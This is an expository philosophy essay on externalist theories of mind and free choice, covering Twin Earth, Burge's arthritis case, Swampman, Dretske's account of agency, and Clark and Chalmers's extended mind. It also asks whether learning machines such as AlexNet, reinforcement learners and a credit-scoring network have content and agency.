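# Externalist Models of Mind, the Location of Agency and Free Choice

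## What externalism claims and what free choice requires

In the philosophy of mind, externalism is the view that what happens inside a person's body does not always determine what happens in their mind. Free will is a kind of control that people have over their choices and actions. Both subjects bear on the question of where a person makes a choice.

On Monday evening a shopper, Ruth, writes a list: flour, eggs, lemons. In the shop on Tuesday she reads "lemons" and puts four in her basket, though she has forgotten what they were for. Where did she choose the lemons? Perhaps she chose them in her brain on Monday, when she wrote the word, or in the shop on Tuesday, since she could still have walked past the fruit. Or perhaps the choosing stretched over both days and the slip of paper was part of it, as a memory would have been if she had kept the list in her head.

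Part of the difficulty is that asking "where" combines three questions. The first is where the parts of the process lie, and whether any of them lie outside Ruth's skin. The second is which system is the agent, where an agent is something that acts for goals of its own rather than merely moving or being moved. Ruth is the obvious candidate, and Ruth together with her list is a stranger one. "The location of agency" means the answer to this second question, along with an account of which parts of the agent make the difference to what it does. The third question is what the source of the action is, in the sense that makes the action the agent's own.

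What a process includes, who the agent is and where the action originates can change separately. Suppose Ruth shops from a list she wrote. If she memorizes the list and throws it away, the paper is no longer part of the process, but she is still the agent and the purchase still originates in her plan. If her brother instead adds "gin" to the list in a good imitation of her handwriting, the process has the same parts as before and Ruth still does the buying, but the purchase of the gin originates at least partly in her brother's wish.

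### Internalism and three externalist claims

Internalism about a given kind of mental fact is the view that what is inside the body, usually the brain, fixes facts of that kind. A person can be an internalist about pain and an externalist about belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* defines internalism about the content of thoughts as the claim that only the thinker's body, and the brain in particular, settles what the thoughts are about. On this view, two exact physical duplicates would think exactly the same things. Externalists need only hold that the body does not fix every kind of mental fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* explains that they can grant that the body fixes many mental facts and does much to shape the rest.

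Content externalism is the view that what a thought or intention is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. Its best-known argument comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). Putnam attacked a pair of assumptions that he found throughout earlier theories of meaning: that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that the meaning of a word determines which things the word applies to. If both hold, two people in the same psychological state must apply their words to the same things. He was speaking of psychological states in a narrow sense, states that presuppose the existence of nothing besides the person who is in them. (Jealousy, as people ordinarily speak of it, is not narrow, since Ruth cannot be jealous of her brother unless she has one.)

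Putnam then imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes and seas looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different and very complicated chemical formula, which he shortens to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knows the chemistry, Oscar₁ lives on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth. The two may be exact duplicates in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Yet "water" applies to H₂O when Oscar₁ says it and to XYZ when Oscar₂ does, and nothing in their heads accounts for the difference.

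Putnam holds that even in 1750 the word "water" did not apply to both liquids. Someone who teaches the word by pointing at a glass means whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and finding out whether two samples are the same liquid can take a great deal of research. An English speaker of 1750 who met XYZ might have called it water, but would have been mistaken. The example has a flaw, since human bodies contain a good deal of water and so the Oscars cannot match molecule for molecule. This matters little to the argument, because Putnam gives another version with aluminium and molybdenum, which trade places and names on Twin Earth and which most speakers cannot tell apart.

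Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, people report a belief with a "that" clause, as in "Oscar believes that water is wet", and the sentence inside the clause gives the content of the belief. If that sentence means different things on the two planets, the two Oscars' beliefs differ in content too. Some philosophers accept this and add that the Oscars also share a second, "narrow" kind of content. Jerry Fodor took narrow content to be a rule that yields a thought about water when the thinker is on Earth and a thought about XYZ when the thinker is on Twin Earth. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block objected that such a rule is not itself true or false of anything, and so hardly counts as content.

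The extended mind thesis is the view that outside objects can be working parts of a person's mental states or processes. It concerns what carries a thought, as ink carries a sentence, and leaves open what the thought is about. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to store addresses that other people would remember. On this view, Ruth's list, or her use of it, was part of her remembering to buy lemons.

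Phenomenal externalism is the view that conscious experience itself depends on, or is identical with, things outside the body. Suppose Ruth looks at a lemon and has a conscious experience of yellow. An internalist about experience holds that a brain in the same state as hers would have the same experience even if a scientist were keeping it alive in a vat, with no lemon nearby. Phenomenal externalists deny this, and accepting their view means giving up more than accepting either of the other two externalist claims. In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Adam Pautz finds a stronger empirical case for internalism about experience than for externalism, and he does not think the most discussed argument for externalism is decisive.

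### Holding one claim without the others

A person can accept Putnam's argument and still hold that every thought is inside the skull. Donald Davidson's example of sunburn illustrates this. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun produced it, so two patches of skin could match in every detail even though only one is sunburnt. The sunburn is still on the skin. In the same way, Oscar's surroundings can help determine which belief he has while the belief stays in his head. Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head" suggests a conclusion about location that his argument does not support.

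The content of an experience can also vary independently of what the experience is like. *Qualia internalism* gives the example of two experiences that match in every respect except that each is of a different identical twin. If people and objects can be among the contents of an experience, these two differ in content, even though the perceivers may be internal duplicates. It is still plausible that what the experiences are like depends only on what is inside the perceiver.

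Defenders of the extended mind thesis can likewise hold that the two Oscars think the same thoughts and that a notebook can carry a thought. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, two of the best-known defenders, doubt that consciousness extends beyond the body. A common reason for that doubt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that outside structures cannot pass information fast enough to sustain experience. Someone who thinks that seeing yellow partly consists in a relation to yellow things can still hold that memory and reasoning take place entirely in the brain.

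This shows only that the claims do not entail one another. A further premise can still connect them, as Gertler (2007) argues in *Content externalism and the epistemic conception of the self*. She notes that many philosophers combine externalism about content with internalism about the self, and also define the boundary of the self by what a person knows and how. She calls this combination unstable, though not incoherent. Since she finds the epistemic way of drawing the boundary highly plausible, she concludes that philosophers should either give up content externalism or accept that the mind extends into the world. Her argument bears on which system is the agent, a question that Twin Earth alone does not address.

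### Being a part and being a cause

Constitution here means being a part of something, as opposed to causing or influencing it. A loaf of bread needs both flour and a hot oven, but only the flour is part of the loaf. Sunburn involves a looser relation. A burn is a sunburn because the sun caused it, though the sun is not part of the burn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "constitutive" in this looser sense when it describes content externalism as the view that contents depend "in a constitutive manner" on outside things. Content externalists need not hold that outside things, such as lakes, are parts of anyone's beliefs.

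Removing something and seeing what fails doesn't show whether it was a part or only a cause. A loaf requires both flour and an oven, but only the flour is part of the loaf. Similarly, Ruth would have come home without lemons if she had lost her list, but that doesn't show that the list was part of her mind. Fred Adams, Ken Aizawa and Robert Rupert make this objection to the extended mind thesis. The rival view is that cognition is "embedded", meaning that people rely heavily on tools and surroundings, but the thinking happens in the head. Pen and paper make long division easier for the brain, and an embedded theorist can accept this without counting the paper as part of the mind. "Scaffolding" refers to the tools, routines and other people that a person relies on to think or to keep to a plan, and leaves open whether they are parts of the mind or only causes.

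### What free choice requires

When people exercise free will, their choices are "up to them". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) distinguishes two common ways of understanding this phrase. A choice may be up to someone because they are able to choose otherwise, or because they are its source. Many philosophers think free will requires both.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, treats three conditions as jointly sufficient for free will. Intentional agency is the capacity to act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Alternative possibilities are different courses of action that the agent could take. Causal control means that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are the causes that make the difference to what the agent does. Ruth seems to meet all three conditions. She shops for a purpose, she could leave the lemons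 on the shelf, and whether they end up in the basket depends on what she intends. A sleepwalker who knocks over a display does not meet all three. From here on, free will means the capacity to choose between alternatives and to control the resulting action.

The extended mind thesis affects what counts as a person's causal control. If Ruth's list carries one of her own mental states, then a difference the list makes is a difference she makes. If it does not, the list is an outside influence, and her control lies in how she responds to it.

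Free choice also requires that the agent be the source of the choice. Thomas Reid held in 1788 that if another being causes the determination of someone's will, whether directly or "by means and instruments under his direction", the deed belongs to that other being. The word "gin" that Ruth's brother forged is an instrument of this kind, though a weak one, because she might have stopped at the word and wondered about it.

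Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together leave only one possible future. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Carl Ginet and Peter van Inwagen developed the main argument for incompatibilism. If determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the remote past nor the laws are up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

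Older compatibilists answered that being able to do otherwise means only that a person would have done otherwise if they had chosen to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free will tests this answer with the example of Luke, whose fear of open spaces is so strong that he cannot choose to go outside. It may be true that Luke would go outside if he chose to, but he is plainly not free to do so.

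Harry Frankfurt instead offered examples meant to show that a person can be responsible without having any alternative. In a version by John Martin Fischer, a surgeon named Black puts a device in Jones's brain that will make Jones vote for Clinton if he shows any inclination to vote for Bush. Jones decides to vote for Clinton on his own, and the device never acts. Many judge that Jones is responsible for his vote even though he could not have voted otherwise. Critics reply that the example either assumes determinism, and so cannot persuade an incompatibilist, or leaves Jones some chance of deciding differently. The dispute continues, but it has led many compatibilists to focus on the source of an action rather than on whether the agent had alternatives.

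Fischer and Mark Ravizza based a compatibilist account of that source on reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ. They apply this test to the process that actually produced the action. The agent must be able to understand the relevant reasons, including moral ones. There must also be some possible situation, under the same laws of nature, in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same process leads the agent to do otherwise for that reason. Luke's phobia fails the test because it would keep him indoors whatever reasons he had to leave.

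Suppose the shop puts up a notice that the lemons have a coating to which Ruth is allergic. If she would put them back, the process behind her purchase can respond to reasons, but if she would still buy whatever was on her list, it probably cannot. The answer depends largely on what counts as the process, since the written list alone cannot respond to the notice, while Ruth reading it in the shop can. The question of where the parts of a choice are located therefore arises even in a theory of free will that is unrelated to externalism about the mind.

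Externalism suggests two opposite expectations about machines. One is that if no human choice was ever made wholly inside a head, the lack of an identifiable chooser inside a computer system is hardly evidence that the system can't choose. List makes a similar point without relying on externalism, arguing that if free will required a homunculus, a little person inside who decides, then AI systems would be unlikely to have free will, but so would humans.

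On the other hand, choice may depend on a living body, a community or a past, which a machine could lack even if it matched a person part for part on the inside. Enactivists hold that mind and agency consist in a self-maintaining body's active dealings with its surroundings. Historical externalists hold that whether people act freely depends partly on how they came by their attitudes. Farnsworth, one of the sceptics List cites, held in 2017 that the main obstacle to free will in present-day robots is that they are not "Kantian wholes", roughly, things whose parts produce and sustain one another as an organism's do. The hopeful expectation draws mostly on the extended mind thesis and the doubtful one mostly on enactivism and claims about history, so evidence for one of these views may not bear on the others.

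## Intentions whose content depends on the outside world

Ruth put lemons in her basket because she intended to buy lemons. Her intention, like a belief, was about something, so the Twin Earth argument covers intentions as well as beliefs. Donald Davidson (1987), in *Knowing One's Own Mind*, argues that because people can usually put their thoughts into words correctly, the outside circumstances that help determine what their words mean also help determine what they want and intend.

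When each of the two Oscars goes to the kitchen for a glass of what he calls "water", Oscar₁ intends to fetch water and Oscar₂ intends to fetch XYZ. If someone had swapped the two men overnight, each would come back with the wrong liquid, without noticing that he had failed to do what he intended. Neither man is freer than the other, since each could have fetched a drink or stayed thirsty. Content externalism, taken alone, bears on what people choose between but leaves open how much control they have over the choice.

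### Depending on other people's words

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that the surroundings that matter include how other people use words. He imagines a man with many true beliefs about his arthritis, for example that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The man also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

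Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history from birth, in a community where doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. The word doesn't mean arthritis there. The man has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept of arthritis. So he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, though he says the same words and everything inside him is the same.

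The case also applies to intentions. Suppose the man books an appointment to have "the arthritis in my thigh" treated. In the actual community he intends something that no doctor can do, while in the imagined community he intends something that an ordinary clinic might easily do.

Davidson was not persuaded. He had once thought that only calcium deposits caused arthritis. Suppose that, at that time, he and his friend Arthur, who knew better, had both said "Carl has arthritis". On Burge's account they would have expressed the same belief. But someone reporting this to a doctor trying to diagnose Carl from a distance would need to add that Davidson had an odd idea of arthritis, and Davidson thinks this shows that the simple report was not quite right. Burge can reply that the report was true but misleading. He also gets some support from the reaction of the patient in his own example, who accepts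 that he was wrong about the illness he already had in mind. A man with a private notion of arthritis could instead have told the doctor that they were talking about different things.

If outside facts help determine what people intend, they might not know what they intend, which would be a problem for a theory of free choice. Davidson thinks this worry comes from picturing thoughts as objects that the mind inspects, since people can be ignorant of something about any object. He proposes giving up this picture. The things to which a speaker regularly applies a word give it its meaning, so she cannot be applying it wrongly most of the time. Oscar₁ is therefore right when he says that he intends to fetch water, even though he couldn't tell water from XYZ. This answer works less well where other people's usage determines the meaning, which is one of Davidson's reasons for rejecting Burge's version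 of externalism.

Burge and Davidson also disagree about whether an intention can be an event in the brain. Burge argued that a thought is not identical to a physical event in the brain. In a different community, the physical event in the man's brain could have been the same, but his thought would have had a different content and so would have been a different thought. Davidson agrees that thoughts with different contents are different events, but replies that events in two matching brains are also different events, with different causes, however closely they resemble each other. Neither position requires thoughts to be outside the skull. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Foundations of Mind*, a volume of Burge's essays that includes the arthritis paper, even Burge can be read as keeping meanings in the head.

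### A duplicate with no past

Davidson's own thought experiment describes a creature with no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy there. Nobody can tell the difference. Yet Davidson denies that Swampman recognises his friends, because Swampman has never met anyone. Nor does Swampman mean anything by "house", because he never learned the word. Davidson doesn't see how Swampman can have any thoughts. If that is right, Swampman has no intentions either, so he does not intend to go home when he walks to Davidson's house.

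Many people feel that any theory that denies Swampman thoughts must be wrong. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* puts their case by adapting Shylock's speech from *The Merchant of Venice*: Swampman has eyes, hands and senses, and he laughs if someone tickles him.

Horgan takes a position in between in *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*. He argues that conscious experience by itself gives thoughts a basic kind of content, which a person shares with any physical duplicate, even a brain in a vat. The duplicate would also have the same experience of acting, of being the source of its own movements. But the thoughts of a brain in a vat would not refer to particular people and substances, because that requires links to the outside world. This suggests that Swampman thinks something when he sees a face at the door, but does not think of Davidson's old friend. That conclusion fits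 the ordinary reaction to the story better than Davidson's verdict does, though it depends on Horgan's claim that experience can supply content by itself.

In a footnote, Davidson adds that he is not denying that things created by accident or built by somebody can think. Swampman needs time to acquire a history of interacting with the things around him, and he can't have intentions without it. Whether a person acts freely on intentions that somebody else planted is a separate question, because that person does have intentions.

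Davidson doesn't say how long Swampman would need to acquire real intentions. Whenever he formed his first one, nothing in his movements would show it, since he already moved just as Davidson would have. That makes it hard to see what the content of an intention contributes to behaviour.

### Whether content makes a difference to behaviour

The difficulty can take the form of a short argument:

1. Inner states cause a person's movements, and only the inner features of those states matter to which movements they cause.
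2. The content of an intention depends partly on outside facts, which can vary while the inner features stay the same.
3. Therefore the content of an intention makes no difference to how the person moves.

The conclusion is compatible with intentions causing movements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* distinguishes whether an event causes something from which of its properties matter. When someone slips on a banana peel, the peel causes the fall. Its slipperiness matters but its yellowness doesn't, because a slippery peel of another colour would have caused the same fall. The worry is that an intention's content, like the peel's colour, makes no difference to what the intention causes.

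The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* retells Dretske's analogy between people and vending machines. Gus puts a quarter into a machine. The coin is a quarter partly because it came from a United States mint, but the machine responds only to features such as size and weight, so a good counterfeit would work as well. If brains are like the machine, then Ruth's brain state moved her arm, but its being about lemons played no part in the movement, just as the coin's origin in the mint played no part in the machine's response.

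This would undermine causal control, List's third condition for free will, which requires that a person's intentions make the difference to what they do. If what an intention is about never affects what a person does, Ruth does not control what she buys by intending to buy one thing rather than another.

One reply is that the argument varies the surroundings while holding the brain fixed, whereas in ordinary life the two vary together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Lilian, who reaches for a glass because she believes that it contains water. If she hadn't believed this, her brain would have been in a different state and she wouldn't have reached, so her behaviour depends on what she believes. But behaviour can depend on a property in this way merely because that property accompanies the one that causes the behaviour. If slippery peels were always yellow and other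 peels never were, falls would depend on colour too, even though slipperiness caused them.

Others, including Horgan, look for a kind of content that is wholly internal, so that content can be among the features that premise 1 allows to matter. The critics reply that, in the vending machine example, a quarter and a perfect counterfeit could likewise be said to share a "narrow value", but this would hardly resemble money. The comparison is unfair to Horgan, because he bases narrow content on conscious experience rather than inventing it to solve the causal problem. It has more force against people who have no independent account of what the shared content is.

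In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) rejects the assumption behind the first premise, that a mental state's causal powers depend only on its inner structure. He thinks even philosophers who want to preserve a causal role for content, such as Dretske, concede too much by accepting this assumption.

A more common reply distinguishes actions from movements. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, sets out the problem with an everyday case. He raised his arm to turn on his computer, and there must be a neurophysiological explanation of why the arm moved. But raising an arm is more than the arm's going up, which could also happen if somebody else lifted it. Similarly, Lilian's reaching is an attempt to get water because a belief about water led to it. A duplicate on Twin Earth who moved in the same way would be trying to get XYZ. Content therefore makes a difference to which action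 Lilian performs, though not to the path of her hand.

Critics suspect that this reply is only a matter of description. If people label an action by the content of the belief behind it, the two are bound to match, and the brain's inner features may still cause the action on their own. The suspicion is reasonable, but the reply does show that the argument proves less than it seems to, because people choose between actions, such as buying lemons or leaving them, and rarely between paths that an arm might take.

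Dretske added a causal account to this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats a piece of behaviour as a whole process in which an inner state causes a movement. A triggering cause sets off the process, and only the inner features of the state matter at this stage. A structuring cause explains why that kind of state came to cause that kind of movement. For example, Lilian raises her hand in class because she wants the teacher's attention and believes that raising it will work. Her belief came to cause this movement during learning, because it indicated something true about classrooms.

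On Dretske's account, content has a real causal role, but mostly in the past. By the time Lilian raises her hand, learning has already shaped her brain, yet people ordinarily think that their reasons matter at the moment they act. Critics also question whether outside facts could have shaped the brain even during learning, since each change in a brain responds only to local conditions. Dretske can answer that the changes would not have happened if the outside facts had been different. Lilian's defenders relied on the same kind of dependence, so his account succeeds only if such dependence is enough for causal relevance.

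### Plants, thermostats and birds

In *Machines, Plants and Animals: The Origins of Agency* (1999), Dretske used this account to separate agents from other things that respond to their surroundings. His main requirement, quoted in Bauer's *Normativity without Artifice* (2007), is that "the thinking must explain the doing," so it is not enough for a creature to both think and move.

Dretske discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He rejects botanists' claim that it does so "in order to" attract pollinators, because it would change colour whether or not any pollinators came. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, adds the example of a thermostat. A state inside the plant tracks the season and causes the colour change, and a state inside the thermostat tracks the temperature and switches on the heating. Neither state gained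 its role through the system's own learning.

Butlin contrasts them with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system already enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at one while exploring and finds it palatable, and with repetition the visual state comes to cause pecking. This happens partly because the state correlates with red pellets. For Dretske, the state now represents red pellets, and the pecking is an action because this correlation helps explain it.

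Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why the connection must be learned, since evolution or a designer could set up the same one. Replying that plants and thermostats would otherwise count as agents only repeats the judgement that they are not. Butlin suggests that a better defence may be that agents need autonomy, meaning some independence from the information that went into their original construction. The bird has some because it learned something about pellets that was not built into it. Butlin grants that the learning requirement still needs a fuller justification.

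The requirement seems to exclude machines, and in 1993 Dretske wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible because an artificial thing is not a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had discussed learning in artificial neural networks. Engineers set up a procedure that adjusts such a network's connections in response to examples, rather than wiring its inner states to its outputs by hand.

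AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories, illustrates this. For each training image, it assigned a probability to every category, and the training procedure then adjusted its connections to make the correct label more likely. After enough images, some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda" because of that correlation. So AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions. Butlin takes this to show that the conditions are too weak, because AlexNet pursues no goal.

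He proposes that the learning must also be sensitive to what an output leads to. In reinforcement learning a system receives a numerical reward, and its outputs affect what it meets next. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a factor that usually makes later rewards count for less.

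Suppose a game gives nothing for opening a door and 10 points for walking through it, which ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update closes half the gap. The first walk through the door produces a gap of 10 and raises the estimate for walking through to 5. The next time the system opens the door, the gap for opening it is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. The system learns to open the door because of what opening it makes possible. Butlin considers this enough for a minimal kind of agency, which AlexNet lacks.

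Butlin's view leads to a machine version of the Swampman case. Engineers could record what a reinforcement learner does in every situation and train a second network to copy it, using the method used for AlexNet. The two would behave alike, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent, just as he thinks Swampman would not be an agent at first. His main argument against judging agency only by how a system works now is that this approach has trouble separating AlexNet from a game-playing reinforcement learner, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. Readers who are less confident than Butlin that AlexNet is not an agent will find this argument less compelling.

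Butlin also denied agency to language models trained only to predict the next word, such as GPT-3, because their outputs during training did not affect their later inputs. That reason would not apply to a language model that was then rewarded for completing multi-step tasks, where each output changes what the model reads next.

### Borrowed content

A network could meet Dretske's conditions and still get its content from the people who trained it. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) use an imaginary credit-scoring network called SmartCredit to examine where a network's content comes from. SmartCredit gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550, and her bank turns down her mortgage application. Lucie asks what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness.

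The bank shows her a diagram of ten layers with 128 units each and about 150,000 connections. This doesn't help, because credit appears nowhere in the diagram, and the same starting program, trained on different data, could have predicted political affiliation or favourite films instead. SmartCredit is connected with credit because its designers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those that human assessors had given.

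Cappelen and Dever conclude that theories of content for AI systems should be externalist. They start from Saul Kripke's account of names, in which a name refers to a person because a chain of speakers links its use to an occasion when somebody gave that person the name. A speaker can be wrong about nearly everything else concerning the person and still refer to them. Similarly, the outputs of SmartCredit, an AI system they use as an example, are about credit risk because of their causal history. Cappelen and Dever argue that existing externalist theories rely too much on peculiarly human ways of connecting words with things, and need to be restated in more general terms before they can apply to machines.

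The standard objection is that such content is only borrowed. A map is about a city because people made it and read it that way, and perhaps 550 is about Lucie's credit only because assessors supplied the examples and the bank reads the result. In an earlier paper, "Machines and the Mental", Dretske drew a related distinction between people, who respond to what symbols mean, and machines, which respond only to the symbols that have the meaning. Beckermann replies in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* that merely having a meaning is not among a symbol's causal properties, even when the symbol affects a human being. The vending machine argument supports him. If responding only to a symbol's inner features rules out thought, it threatens to rule out human thought as well.

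Borrowing cannot by itself be the fault either. Burge's patient borrows the meaning of "arthritis" from doctors, and his fear about his thigh is still his own. But he also has aches, a thigh and years of experience with both, and he accepts the doctor's correction because he wants to know what is wrong with him. SmartCredit has nothing comparable, and it was trained only to agree with the assessors. If its designers had instead trained it on which borrowers later repaid their loans, its link with creditworthiness would not have depended on anyone's opinion. The designers would still have decided what to reward, though, so this weakens the objection without removing it. A system that learned from the results of its own actions, as the bird did, would borrow even less.

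Even if the content of SmartCredit's states did not depend on anyone, that content would not give it an intention, because a score can be about Lucie without being a plan to do anything to her. Free choice requires intentions, and intentions must be about something, so a system whose states were about nothing could not choose freely. But intentions with content are not enough for freedom. Luke's phobia keeps him indoors, even though he can think about his garden just as well as his neighbours can and fully intends to stay inside when he does.

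## When an outside object counts as part of the mind

Content externalism leaves open where a thought is located. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that some beliefs have parts outside the body. Their main example is two visits to the Museum of Modern Art in New York.

Inga hears about an exhibition at the museum and decides to go. She recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears about the exhibition and decides to go too. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down whatever he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He finds the museum's address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

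Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, just as people believe countless things that they aren't currently thinking about. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto before he opens his notebook. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether stored information carries one of a person's beliefs depends on how it guides what the person thinks and does, wherever it is.
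2. The address in Otto's notebook guides him in the same way as the address in Inga's memory guides her.
3. The address in Inga's memory carries one of her beliefs, even before she recalls it.
4. Therefore the address in Otto's notebook carries one of his beliefs, even before he looks it up.

The notebook is outside Otto's body, so part of his mind is too. Few people would reject premise 3, because they would then have to say that people believe only what they are thinking about at the moment.

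Premise 1 is close to what philosophers call the parity principle, which says that something in the outside world is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that would clearly count as thinking in the head. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but about 300 on the screen, including the time needed to select the button. They also found that players often turn a shape on the screen to see whether it will fit. If an implant in a player's brain turned the shapes, its work would look like part of the player's thinking, and under the parity principle the same applies to the button.

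Clark and Chalmers add that their kind of externalism can explain behaviour. The two Oscars move in the same way whatever their thoughts are about. But suppose that Otto has a twin who matches him exactly inside the skin but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin will walk to 51st Street. The notebook therefore affects what he does, but this doesn't show that it is part of his mind, because by the time he sets off he has read a different address and his brain no longer matches Otto's.

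### Conditions on the object

Clark and Chalmers do not count every note as a belief, and they list four features that make Otto's case a clear one. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, he can get at the information easily, he accepts it automatically when he reads it, and it is there because he consciously accepted it in the past. They regard the first three as crucial but are unsure about the fourth, since people may pick up ordinary beliefs without noticing.

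If the same conditions apply to plans, Ruth's shopping list probably doesn't meet them, because she wrote it for one trip and doesn't rely on it in her daily life. The word "gin", which her brother forged, more clearly fails to meet them, since Ruth had never decided to buy any.

Other philosophers want stricter conditions. Kim Sterelny points out that millions of people find their way around London with the same Underground map, which is a reason to trust it. But the map belongs to nobody in particular, so it is a poor candidate for being part of anyone's mind. Sterelny would require that the person has both tailored the object to their own use and adapted their habits of thought to it, as Otto seems to have done with his notebook.

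Robert Clowes asks what would happen if Otto relied on an online map that strangers could edit. Even if he had customized it heavily and used it every day, its contents could change without his noticing or being able to change them back. Clowes therefore adds that the person must be able, at least to some degree, to check the contents, protect them from unwanted changes and revise them. Otto can do this with a paper notebook, because he knows his own handwriting and can cross things out. Clowes doesn't require complete transparency, since people have little insight into much of what their own brains do.

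This requirement is compatible with automatic acceptance if Otto usually trusts the notebook but can question an entry that looks wrong. That ability also matters for free choice, because without it whoever edits the map could steer Otto, and he would have no way to resist.

### Being coupled and being a part

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. Two things are coupled when they regularly affect each other. Adams and Aizawa accuse defenders of the extended mind of inferring that an object is part of a thinker's mind from the fact that it is coupled to the thinker. This inference is invalid. For example, the nerve cells that lead to a muscle make it contract, but they aren't part of the muscle, and the release of chemicals from those cells isn't part of the contraction.

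Clark replied to Adams and Aizawa that nobody supposes the pencil thinks. A single cell in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think there is a spiral in front of the monkey either, but it is part of a system that sees one. Clark is asking when an object becomes part of a larger thinking system, and he agrees that most kinds of coupling are not enough. The four conditions were meant to pick out the kind that allows information to function as a belief.

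That answers the charge of a simple fallacy, because the argument about Otto relies on premise 1 and not on coupling alone. But premise 1 still needs support. Adams and Aizawa hold that whether a process is cognitive depends on its own nature, not on how it is connected to a thinker. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that it must be a certain kind of causal process and must involve content that is not borrowed.

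The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from the conventions of English. Adams and Aizawa argue that brain states normally get their content in some other way. People can agree that a white flag will mean surrender because they can all see the flag, but they can't agree on what a particular group of neurons will mean because they have no way of picking out those neurons.

Clark answers by imagining Martians who store exact images of pages they have seen and read them later. These images, like the notebook, have only borrowed content, but it would be natural to count them as part of a Martian's memory even before the Martian reads them. He also argues that a requirement on a whole need not apply to each of its parts. A moral agent must be able to think about the good of others, but no one expects this of every part of the agent. When Otto reads his notebook, many states in his brain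 have content of their own, and Clark thinks this is enough.

An unread notebook is harder for Clark to explain, since nothing with content of its own is active in it. He replies that having a belief one isn't thinking about means being ready to use the information when needed, as Otto is. This seems right about belief, but it again relies on premise 1, which Adams and Aizawa reject.

Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, argues against the demand for unborrowed content. Adams and Aizawa concede that borrowed and unborrowed representations can have the same content and differ only in how they got it, and Menary concludes that the distinction is unimportant for the study of thinking. This may be too quick, because some externalists think that how a state got its content matters a great deal. Davidson, for example, held that Swampman has no thoughts because it lacks the right past.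 But Otto's notebook entries do have a suitable past, since he wrote them himself after learning the facts.

### Using a notebook and remembering

Clark and Chalmers consider several differences between the notebook and Inga's memory and find them shallow. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto doesn't have his notebook in the shower, but Inga similarly doesn't have her memories when she is asleep. Otto has to use his eyes to get the address, but the robot in the *Terminator* films also sees its memories as text in its field of vision, and they still seem to be memories.

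Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, points to differences that psychologists have measured. In one kind of experiment, people memorize a list of married couples. The experimenter then says that the couples have all divorced and remarried, and asks people to learn the new pairs. They learn these more slowly than they would learn pairs of new names, because their memory of the old pairs interferes. Someone who wrote down both lists would not have this trouble.

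People also remember a pair of words, such as "cow" and "ball", better if they make up a sentence connecting them than if they read someone else's, such as "The cow chased the ball". If they have a notebook open in front of them, it should make no difference who made up the sentence. Rupert concludes that internal memory and notebooks are different kinds of thing. He thinks a category broad enough to include both would explain very little.

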